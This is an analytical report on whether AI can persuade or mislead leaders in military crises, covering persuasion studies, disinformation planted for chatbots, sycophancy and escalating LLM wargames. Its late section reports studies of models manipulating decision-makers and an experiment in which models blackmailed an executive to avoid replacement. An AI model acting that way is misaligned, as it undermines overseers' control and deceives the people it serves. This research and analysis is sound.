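In the British study, telling the AI to argue with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. That gain was about five times the gain from tailoring. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Some psychological techniques, such as recasting the issue in the listener's moral terms, did worse than the plain instruction.

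Training for persuasion made a similar difference. Hackenburg and colleagues used about 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method increased a small open model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A private group could therefore build a capable persuader without access to the largest systems.

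The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the AI's claims were accurate. When a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making many claims quickly than the cause of the persuasion, since instructing one model to make things up didn't make it more convincing.

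In the most persuasive combinations the researchers could identify, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and about 30% of them (six or seven) were inaccurate. A volunteer chatting alone has little reason to check any of these claims, but a leader has staff who can. If seven of the 22 are false, an adviser who checks three at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one false claim.

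Telling a model to use facts does not always make it more persuasive, however. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on newer models. The instruction made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. Across all the conversations, named sources and numbers had no clear link with changes of opinion, but urging the person to do something specific, such as calling a representative, was strongly correlated with them. That correlation may not be causal, because a chatbot may suggest action to people who are already changing their minds.

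The chatbots in that study argued the assigned side in almost every conversation. Claude refused once and discussed both sides instead. A manipulator could probably get a one-sided case on an ordinary political question without bypassing any safeguard.

### AI against human persuaders

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Newer models have outperformed such advertisements. Chen and colleagues tested seven of these models on 19,145 people and found that a chat raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with about 14 for a video advertisement. Part of the difference may come from the format, because a conversation takes more of a person's time and attention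 than a short video.

AI companies and laboratories also run such tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report that draws on work by the Shanghai AI Lab, summarises experiments on nine controversial topics in which more capable models were better at persuading people. Conversations with weaker models often strengthened people's original views.

People paid to persuade are a tougher comparison for AI than advertisements. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz that paid for correct answers. Quiz takers chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human who earned money for persuading them. These partners tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

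Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for wrong answers and to 62% when humans did. This experiment comes closer to manipulation than the political experiments do, because the persuader knew the right answer and argued for the wrong one.

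However, Claude's initial lead of about 13 points over the humans shrank by about one point per question over the ten questions. After quiz takers had stayed confident in a right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed Claude 60% of the time instead of 73%. Catching a human in the same way did not change how often they followed the human later. An AI adviser that gives bad advice may therefore lose credibility quickly, though these quiz takers still followed Claude more often than not.

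The most demanding test pitted AI against people who argue professionally or in competitions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, using models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped to choose the issues, did paid research in advance and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, practising against the AI that had beaten them.

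| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In a further experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. Unlike the opinion ratings, this experiment measured an action that cost participants money.

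The AI's lead came largely from its faster, longer replies. They averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters.

That limit matters in crises because leaders often talk by phone. An AI speaking through a cloned voice can't deliver 294 words in a second, and a president would interrupt a speech that long. On a call, the AI would probably lose much of its advantage over a skilled human. But an AI that only matched a trained debater would still greatly help a hoaxer who isn't one. The AI keeps its full advantage in writing, so a long memo or an exchange of messages with an adviser suits it better. All these experiments used text, so the point about voice is an inference.

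### Voters, and how long the effect lasts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations about real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In Canada, people who talked to an AI favouring Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than people who talked to an AI favouring his rival Pierre Poilievre. Part of that gap came from the second AI reducing support for Carney. The equivalent figures for the American candidates were 2 to 3 points. Telling the AI to avoid facts made it much less persuasive when it argued for Poilievre. In Poland, withholding personal information from the AI made no significant difference to vote choice.

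*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports that support for a candidate typically changed by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than the average political advertisement achieves. About a third of the effect remained after a month, compared with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the British study.

The fading of these effects does not protect a minister in a crisis, because someone who wants her to act tonight does not need her to stay persuaded for a month. It matters more to someone who spends months cultivating an adviser, since he must keep renewing the effect.

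Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and some were still persuaded (Nature Asia, 2025). Because they knew, the experiments mostly tested open argument, whereas manipulators hide their purpose.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

One experiment hid the attempt to persuade, and the effect almost disappeared. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued with them.

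Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 0.49 points. In a ballot on the payment, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden campaign by about one, too little to distinguish from zero.

The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, before it could fade. Even if only 40% of that effect lasted, it would still be about four times as large as the hidden campaign's.

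The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of users had heard the chatbot mention it. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested topics to the home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. If the other 40% were unaffected, the effect on those who heard an argument was still only about 0.06 standard deviations.

The experiment is the best available evidence against the idea that an AI could quietly change someone's views through months of small remarks. It is weaker evidence about officials in a crisis. Volunteers planning holidays give a chatbot few natural openings to discuss welfare policy, and most users heard only a few remarks. A defence minister's staff in a border crisis would ask about the border all day, so a slanted assistant would have far more chances to influence them. In an earlier part of the same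 project, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

### Letters to state legislators

There is less evidence on officials, and it mostly concerns whether they reply. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. The emails argued for positions on guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Students wrote half of them, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the rest.

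*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, by Kreps and Kriner for Brookings, reports that legislators' offices responded to letters written by a 2020 AI model at nearly the same rate as to letters written by citizens. The rates differed by 2% overall and not at all on three of the six issues. Later models write better, but offices now know that such letters exist, so a repeat of the experiment could find a larger or smaller difference.

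A reply does not show that the letter changed anyone's mind. An assistant may have written the reply, and a polite answer commits a legislator to nothing. The experiment is better evidence about getting a reply, which is the first step of an impersonation. The people who posed as Marco Rubio and Susie Wiles also needed an answer before they could try for anything else. Targeted phishing, in which an attacker writes a message to make one person open a link or hand over a password, is similar. The attacker has to make the message seem routine but doesn't have to change the victim's opinions.

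The NATO experiment with a fake news report is the closest thing to a test on military decision-makers. But the public account does not compare the commanders who saw the report with any who did not, so it does not show how much the report changed the decision of those who saw it.

### From paid volunteers to a head of government

Knowing about an issue gives some protection. In the debating study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among people who knew more. Both groups were members of the public, and the difference in knowledge between them is small compared with the difference between either group and a foreign minister with twenty years' experience and a classified briefing.

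Firm opinions may also help people resist persuasion. In the GPT-4 debates, the informed AI had no statistically reliable advantage on the topics people felt most strongly about, though the sample for those topics was small. A leader with a fixed view of an adversary might be hard to argue out of it. But he could be easy to push further in the direction he already leans, as the Allies found with Hitler.

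Experiments have only partly tested whether suspicion protects people from AI persuasion. In about three-quarters of the debates with GPT-4, participants correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI, but GPT-4 was still persuasive. In the quiz, noticing bad advice had a clearer protective effect. This suggests that a general warning about AI protects people less than catching a particular source in a falsehood.

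The experiments provide much less evidence about persuasion when the stakes are high. The quiz takers lost money when they were wrong, and the donors gave away real money, but the sums were small. Someone deciding about a war has good reason to think harder and ask for more evidence. She may also feel fear that a bonus for a quiz answer cannot reproduce.

None of these experiments gave participants advisers. The quiz banned web searches, so people had to choose between their own judgment and that of the stranger in the chat. A president can normally ask someone else, which is probably the biggest difference between a president and a volunteer. But advisers protect a decision only to the extent that they think for themselves. Suppose a message persuades one reader in ten, and an order needs the agreement of the president and two advisers. The message will persuade all three one time in a thousand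 if they judge independently, but the order will be agreed to one time in ten if the advisers defer to the president.

Fatigue, isolation and time pressure could all make persuasion easier, but these studies did not test their effects. Each stage of the GPT-4 debates had a time limit, and the quiz takers could not consult other sources, but these conditions were the same for everyone within each study. Researchers would have to vary the time limit, giving some people five minutes and others an hour, to measure the effect of time pressure. Only long exposure has been tested directly, in the eight-week experiment, but participants received very little exposure over that period.

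Average results also don't reliably predict how one person will respond. According to The Star's *Studies* (2025), David Rand, a senior author of both the British and the election studies, said that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their stated vote, and one in 25 in the United States. Switches on that scale could decide a close election, but an attempt to persuade a president who was as persuadable as those American voters would fail 24 times out of 25.

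Even a small shift could matter to a leader who is already almost convinced enough to act. But the experiments measured agreement with political statements, so they do not show that AI can shift beliefs about an attack.

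## Manipulation through the AI tools that advisers use

An AI tool can mislead a leader who never uses it, because staff use it to search, summarise and draft. A minister will judge a briefing by how much she trusts the adviser who gave it to her, even if a language model wrote part of it.

Leaders already have to trust their intelligence services. In *ai and expertise*, Martin (the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst writing for the CIA's in-house journal) describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service. When the service hands some of that work to a language model, leaders depend on one more thing they cannot inspect.

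An adversary can plant material that an adviser's AI tool then repeats. The tool can also mislead without an adversary, through error or flattery. The most speculative danger is that an AI system will try to influence the people it advises.

### How far governments use language models

In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel commercial language models. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used the platform and about half a million used generative AI almost every day. When the second Trump administration took office, the figure for the whole department was roughly 80,000. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher number from the Pentagon's top AI officer, so the two reports' figures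 probably measure different things.

These totals are of little help in judging how the tools are used in crises, because someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a leave policy counts the same as an analyst who asks it to summarise troop movements. According to *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026), the version of ChatGPT on the platform handles sensitive but unclassified information. But a senior Pentagon official said at the conference Harper covered that the department will also put the most advanced models on its secret and top secret networks. That would bring the models much closer to the material that reaches a president.

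In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no human helped write it, and that Ellis expects AI assistants in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes his promise that these assistants "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Outsiders cannot tell how much AI-written text, if any, ends up in the president's daily briefing.

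Most evidence of how leaders themselves use chatbots is anecdotal. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea published an answer from Google's Gemini to support his side of a political dispute. His office said he used it to verify legal facts, not to make government decisions (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). Trump said in September 2026 that he uses AI but declined to say how. In November a Downing Street aide asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft speech for the prime minister, and the government said it had not used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*).

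*How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes an anecdote from Time about Trump consulting a chatbot the month before he ordered the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. When Elon Musk visited the Oval Office in December 2025, Trump spent hours asking questions of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, including how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. An official who was present said Grok answered that Maduro was a deeply unpopular dictator and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. Crowds did celebrate after the capture, and Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

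This does not show that Grok changed the decision, since Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats and Maduro's unpopularity was widely known. There is also no evidence that anyone slanted the answer. The worry is that Trump may have learned to trust Grok with harder questions, when a correct answer to an easy one does not show that it can answer them.

Two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, then asked the White House to preserve everything that Trump and his staff had typed into chatbots on official business, along with the replies. They warned that chatbots can make mistakes and that outsiders, including the developers, could manipulate them. The White House answered that it keeps all required records, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in InternetUA's *Трамп може радитись з ШІ щодо важливих політичних рішень* (2026).

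### Material planted by an adversary

A chatbot draws on the text it was trained on and, increasingly, on web pages it looks up while answering. An adversary can publish many false pages in the hope that some of their claims will appear in its answers. The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites that republish Kremlin-friendly stories in dozens of languages. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspected that they were aimed mainly at search engines and AI systems.

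In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers and debunked them in about 48%.

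*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller effect. Of 416 answers collected from four chatbots, only 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, in most cases with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified. The references came mainly in answers to narrow questions about claims that hardly anyone except the network had covered. The paper therefore attributes them more to a shortage of reliable pages on those subjects, which it calls a data void, than to a successful effort to corrupt the models.

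The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard tested only claims that the network was known to have spread, and a third of its prompts were written as if by a propagandist. An adviser asking ordinary questions would see false claims far less than 33% of the time. NewsGuard's result also does not prove that the network caused the false answers, since chatbots could have picked up the same claims from other Russian sources.

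Data voids are still a concern in a crisis. In the first hour after an explosion on a border, no reliable source has written about it, and whoever publishes first will supply most of what a search can find. Staff who ask a chatbot what happened could get a fluent summary of one side's story. However, no public evidence connects the Pravda network to advice that reached a leader, and a government with satellites and embassies has better sources than a chatbot.

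A tool on a classified network may search intelligence reports instead of the open web. A false web page would not reach such a tool, but false reports from trusted sources, an older problem, still could. If the Abwehr had used a language model in 1944 to summarise its agents' reports, the summary would have included the letters from Garbo, and the reports from Brutus would have seemed to confirm them. Both men were British double agents.

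Checking the sources a chatbot gives is sensible, but Bryson (2026) points out in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* that a chatbot may name a source that had nothing to do with how it produced the answer. A reader can still check whether the source supports the claim. This takes staff time, which is scarce in a crisis, and that scarcity is often the reason for using the tool.

### Error and flattery

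An AI tool might mislead advisers even without an enemy's interference. The false alarm of 1979, when a training tape made the warning system show an attack, is a good test case. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack. A realistic tape contains the same signals as an attack, so recognising the mistake required someone who could look beyond the data. Lin's argument depends on what the AI is connected to. The tape drove the screens at headquarters while the radars and satellites reported nothing unusual, so an AI reading those sensors directly might have noticed the conflict.

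Shanahan warns that a small mistake in one model's output may be fed into several others and have much larger effects by the time it influences a decision. In September 2025, he judged that language models were too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so mistakes are rarer, but staff may also be less inclined to look for them.

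Flattery from an AI model is harder to notice than an error because the user likes the result. Developers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, or to drop a correct answer when he objects. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. An adviser who favours a strike and asks a sycophantic model to assess his plan may present its approval to the president as a second opinion.

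Approval from an AI tool that flatters its user is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an adviser has a 60% chance of being right. An honest tool endorses his view 90% of the time when he is right and 20% of the time when he is wrong, so its endorsement should raise his confidence to 87%. A flattering tool endorses his view 90% of the time when he is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong, so its endorsement should raise his confidence only to 63%. An adviser who mistakes the flattering tool for the honest one will be 87% confident, and in practice he has no easy way to tell which kind he has.

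### Synthetic foresight

Military planners distinguish forecasting from foresight. A forecast estimates how likely something is, while foresight means imagining a range of futures, including improbable ones, so that fewer come as a surprise. "Synthetic foresight" refers to the imagined futures that generative AI produces, and to the worry that leaders will mistake them for forecasts. A language model can describe a Chinese missile attack in convincing detail and estimate its probability as a percentage, although there are no past nuclear wars from which to calculate one.

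According to this argument, the damage happens in stages, each of which narrows the range of options. Planners who see an extreme scenario again and again come to regard it as normal and build it into their plans. The tool then labels an ambiguous move, such as a convoy near a missile base, as hostile with "high confidence", and officers who suggest an innocent explanation look indecisive. Once the government takes precautions, the other side sees them as preparations for an attack and responds, and the tool classifies the response as confirmation.

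The published illustrations of this are fictional. In one, set in 2028, an American system estimates an 82% probability of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa within 96 hours. American forces raise their alert, a Chinese system then puts the chance of an American strike at 91%, and the American estimate rises to 95%. In another, a bombing in Kashmir leads to a similar cycle of alarm between India and Pakistan. Both scenarios were written with help from ChatGPT and other models. They explain the mechanism clearly but are not evidence that real officers would behave this way.

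Adding detail to a story can make it more believable, and a language model can supply detail without limit. In *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. On average, the second group gave a higher probability, even though two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

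A long scenario can be unlikely even when each step seems reasonable. If a path to war has five steps, and each has a 60% chance of following from the one before, the probability of the whole path is about 8%. A reader who finds every paragraph plausible may estimate it at much closer to 60%. If a leader would act at a probability of 30%, that mistake would change the decision.

Other parts of the argument are weaker, such as the prediction that AI would misread restraint. In June 2025 Iran answered American strikes by firing at a US base in Qatar in a way calculated to avoid casualties. On this argument, an AI might have recorded the attack simply as aggression. A crude classifier might have done so, but a current language model that could read the diplomatic reporting would have a fair chance of recognising the signal, because its training text includes many descriptions of such gestures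 by commentators.

### Simulated crises with language models as players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested how language models behave when they run countries themselves. Eight copies of one model played eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days, and each chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The study covered five models and three starting situations, including one with no conflict. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

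In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose its action, so it could bluff. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was much rarer. No model surrendered or fully gave way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a fixed end, but it escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

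That last result is interesting because a manipulator gains so much from haste. Otherwise, a model's choices as a player are weak evidence about what it would do to a human adviser. A player has to pick a move, while a model that helps an adviser can set out several options and let the adviser choose. Nobody dies in the game, and a model that plays a fictional leader may be copying leaders in thrillers and strategy books, which cover wars more than crises that ended without one. Most importantly, these games include no humans, and the danger from even a model that always recommended a nuclear strike would depend on whether anyone followed its advice.

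*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how 214 national security experts and language models played the same fictional US–China crisis. Humans and models broadly agreed on strategy but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When a model simulated a team's discussion, the team members agreed with one another far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the simulated decisions. These last two results are a reason for concern about using models to rehearse or predict arguments among real advisers.

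Exercises that give human experts AI advice are better evidence of how advisers might respond to it. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, hosted a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which the players received AI-generated recommendations. Rather than trusting the advice blindly, they delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind it. In most crises, such a delay would be welcome. But this was a single exercise, and the players knew that their use of AI was being studied. Tired staff who have used the same tool every day for a year may check its advice less carefully.

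People's experience with AI seems to affect how well they judge its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with and without advice from a machine. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust the advice, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and people who knew more judged it better. Most of the Pentagon's language model users started within the past two years, so many of them could be at the stage where people trust AI too much. However, the study gave members of the public a simple task, and officers have training that may protect them from this mistake.

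### AI systems that seek influence themselves

A language model could also mislead advisers in pursuit of an aim that neither its developer nor its user intended. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon researchers, lists "leadership manipulation" among 20 such risks. In the study, the term means that a model identifies important decision-makers and tailors what it tells them so that they loosen safety measures, speed up its deployment or give it more permissions. These leaders are mostly executives and regulators, and the definition does not mention war.

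Two other entries on the list are more relevant to a crisis. One is building trust to exploit it later. The other is "information control", in which a model steers a decision through what it emphasises and leaves out, without saying anything false. Information control resembles what Soviet theorists called reflexive control, except that here nobody is sending the message on purpose.

Kumarage and colleagues tested 11 models with 1,052 invented scenarios. Another AI system compared each answer, and the reasoning behind it, with a checklist of warning signs written for that scenario. It flagged the answer if the signs it found made up more than 30% of the checklist by weight, which would take four signs on a list of ten equally weighted ones. For the group of risks that includes leadership manipulation, the share of flagged answers ranged from 18.4% for GLM-5 to 84.9% for its predecessor, GLM-4.7.

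The 85% figure for GLM-4.7 does not show how often it would manipulate ministers it advised, because the scenarios were designed to give the models an incentive to manipulate. Many were games with hidden information, where bluffing is normal. Each scenario was a single exchange, whereas building trust takes many. Only one AI judge scored the responses, and it could not establish intent. GLM-5 may have improved on GLM-4.7's result because it behaves better, or only because it is better at recognising a test.

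In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic had models act as email assistants at a fictional company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, and models from several other companies did so nearly as often. This shows that models could use a personal weakness against someone with power over them. But blackmail is an open threat rather than manipulation, and Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. The company said it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

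There is no public case of an AI system manipulating a political leader for its own ends. Current evidence justifies testing whether the models that advisers use tend to do this, especially before giving them access to classified networks and months of one minister's correspondence. But it isn't strong enough to treat the danger as equal to that of a foreign intelligence service, which has both a motive and a long record of manipulation.

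### The case for using the tools

Refusing to use AI carries risks too. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, by Leo Keay, argues that nuclear strategy rests on a handful of historical crises and small war games, and that language models can explore far more paths a crisis might take. Keay thinks the King's College simulations were too abstract to reveal much about real escalation. He gave a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, and had it weigh escalation against restraint hundreds of times in scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030.

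In Keay's runs, a side usually turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was at stake. The strikes were mostly limited, and stalemate was the most common result. Keay says exercises with human players support the finding about when sides turn to nuclear weapons, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the model's input included lessons from such exercises. He argues more convincingly that the model shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts. A map of possible paths is useful if it shows a president a way out that her staff had overlooked, even if nobody can say how likely each path is.

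This argument is almost the opposite of the synthetic foresight argument, and each could be right about different staffs. An adviser who asks an AI tool for the most likely Chinese attack will get a vivid description of one. If he asks for five innocent explanations of the same troop movements, he will get those too, probably faster than his colleagues could produce them late at night. The scholars Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler add that a machine's lack of emotion could help leaders see a crisis as their opponent sees it.

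AI may also help expose deception. In 1995, Colonel Leonenko expected computers to do this, though he thought they could also be easier to fool. A model that compares all the reports with one another might have flagged Garbo's two-hour transmission as suspicious. It could also detect that two supposedly independent reports share the same odd phrase. But it can only compare the reports it has, and consulting several models offers little protection if they were all trained on the same text.

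## What the cases show about escalation and attribution

The two deceptions that most clearly affected military decisions, the Allied plan of 1944 and the hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008, did not use AI. AI forgeries have fooled or worried several people in government since 2022, but nobody has traced a military decision to one. The table below compares the main cases. Its fourth column separates impostors from genuine senders who made false claims, because the two require different checks.

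| Case | Target | Channel | What was false | Use of AI | Time to exposure | Attribution | Effect on a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normandy deception, 1944 | Hitler and his high command | Double agents, radio traffic, decoys | Senders and content | None | Not during the campaign | British and American governments, certain | Probably helped to halt an armoured division |
| Call to Zardari, 2008 | President of Pakistan | Phone | Sender and threat | None reported | About a day | Probably a Pakistani prisoner | Air force alert, though the army chief denied one |
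| Surrender video, March 2022 | Ukrainian soldiers and civilians | Online video | Speaker and content | Yes | Almost none | Unknown | None known |
| Calls to mayors, June 2022 | Mayors of several European capitals | Video call | Sender | Probably none | Minutes to two days | Two Russian comedians claimed it | None known |
| "Dirty bomb" calls, October 2022 | Western and Turkish defence ministers | Phone | Content | None known | Same day | Russian government, openly | None proven |
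| Call to Duda, November 2022 | President of Poland | Phone | Sender | None reported | About seven minutes | Two Russian pranksters, who published it | None known, but he gave away information |
| Marcos recording, April 2024 | Unclear: soldiers, the public or China | YouTube | Speaker and content | Yes | Three to four days | Unknown | None known |
| Call to Cardin, September 2024 | Chair of a US Senate committee | Zoom | Sender | Likely | During the call | Unknown, Russian pranksters suspected | None known |
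| Newspaper page, May 2025 | Pakistan's foreign minister | Image | Content | Probably | After he had quoted it | Unknown | None known |
| Rubio messages, June 2025 | Three foreign ministers, a governor, a member of Congress | Signal | Sender | Yes | At most two and a half weeks | Unknown | None known |
| Paris coup video, December 2025 | The public, and by accident an African leader | Facebook | Content | Yes | When he asked Macron | A teenager in Burkina Faso | None known |
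| Residence claim, December 2025 | President Trump | Phone | Content | None known | Within days | Russia's president, openly | None known |

### What the cases have in common

Most of the messages that worked matched something the target already feared or wanted to believe. Hitler expected the main landing at Calais, Zardari expected India to retaliate for the Mumbai attacks, and Western ministers already thought Russia might use a nuclear weapon. The fake newspaper page appealed to pride instead. The leader who wrote to Macron had no obvious reason to expect a coup in France, which may be why he asked before acting.

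Staff often could have checked a caller's identity but didn't. Zardari's office had a rule about calling back, and Duda's had already fallen for the same two pranksters in 2020. An identity check would not have helped the people who spoke with Shoigu or Putin, because both men really were on the line. Those listeners needed evidence to judge whether what they were told about Ukraine was true.

A second channel usually corrected the error. Mukherjee answered Rice, Macron answered his worried colleague, and American intelligence contradicted Putin. The Germans had no such channel in 1944 because their agents in Britain worked for the British, and that deception lasted longest and probably achieved the most. Correction through a second channel is the clearest pattern in the table, but the choice of cases exaggerates it, since a deception that no second channel exposed would not be public and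 could not appear here.

The AI cases did less damage than many people expected. Al Majalla's *Deepfakes and the New Disinformation War* warned of unusually effective lies that could incite violence or discredit leaders. So far, an ordinary phone call has caused more alarm among governments than any deepfake. But AI played at least a probable part in only six of the cases, and most of those forgers were not trying to start a war. Even if one such forgery in five led to a military decision, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of the six did.

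### A chatbot error that nearly led to a boarding

In August 2026 a leader of US special operations forces warned that AI-enabled deception makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). By then AI had helped produce a false report inside those forces, though as far as anyone knows nobody had set out to deceive them.

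That spring, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported in September that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong.

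The analyst also had AI write up its conclusion as a regular intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional one (Schuler, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, 2026). Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources described similar AI errors elsewhere in the intelligence community (Israel National News, *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, 2026).

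One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is an opinion, and boarding a merchant ship need not lead to war. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Even so, on the public record this false report came closer to a military clash than any AI forgery has.

The report got so far because it came from inside the organisation and looked like every other report. A deepfake sent to a minister's phone has neither advantage. An adversary who fed false material to such a tool might gain both, though there is no sign that anyone did so here.

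### When forgeries become common

In the earlier example, a message that appeared in 50% of real attacks and 1% of other cases raised a leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 2% to about 50%, past the 30% threshold at which she would act.

Now suppose that cheap forgeries make the same message turn up in 10% of cases without an attack. Bayes' rule gives

(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.010 / 0.108 ≈ 0.09

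Her estimate rises only to about 9%, and she waits. Forgers will find it harder to provoke her, but she will also ignore a true warning.

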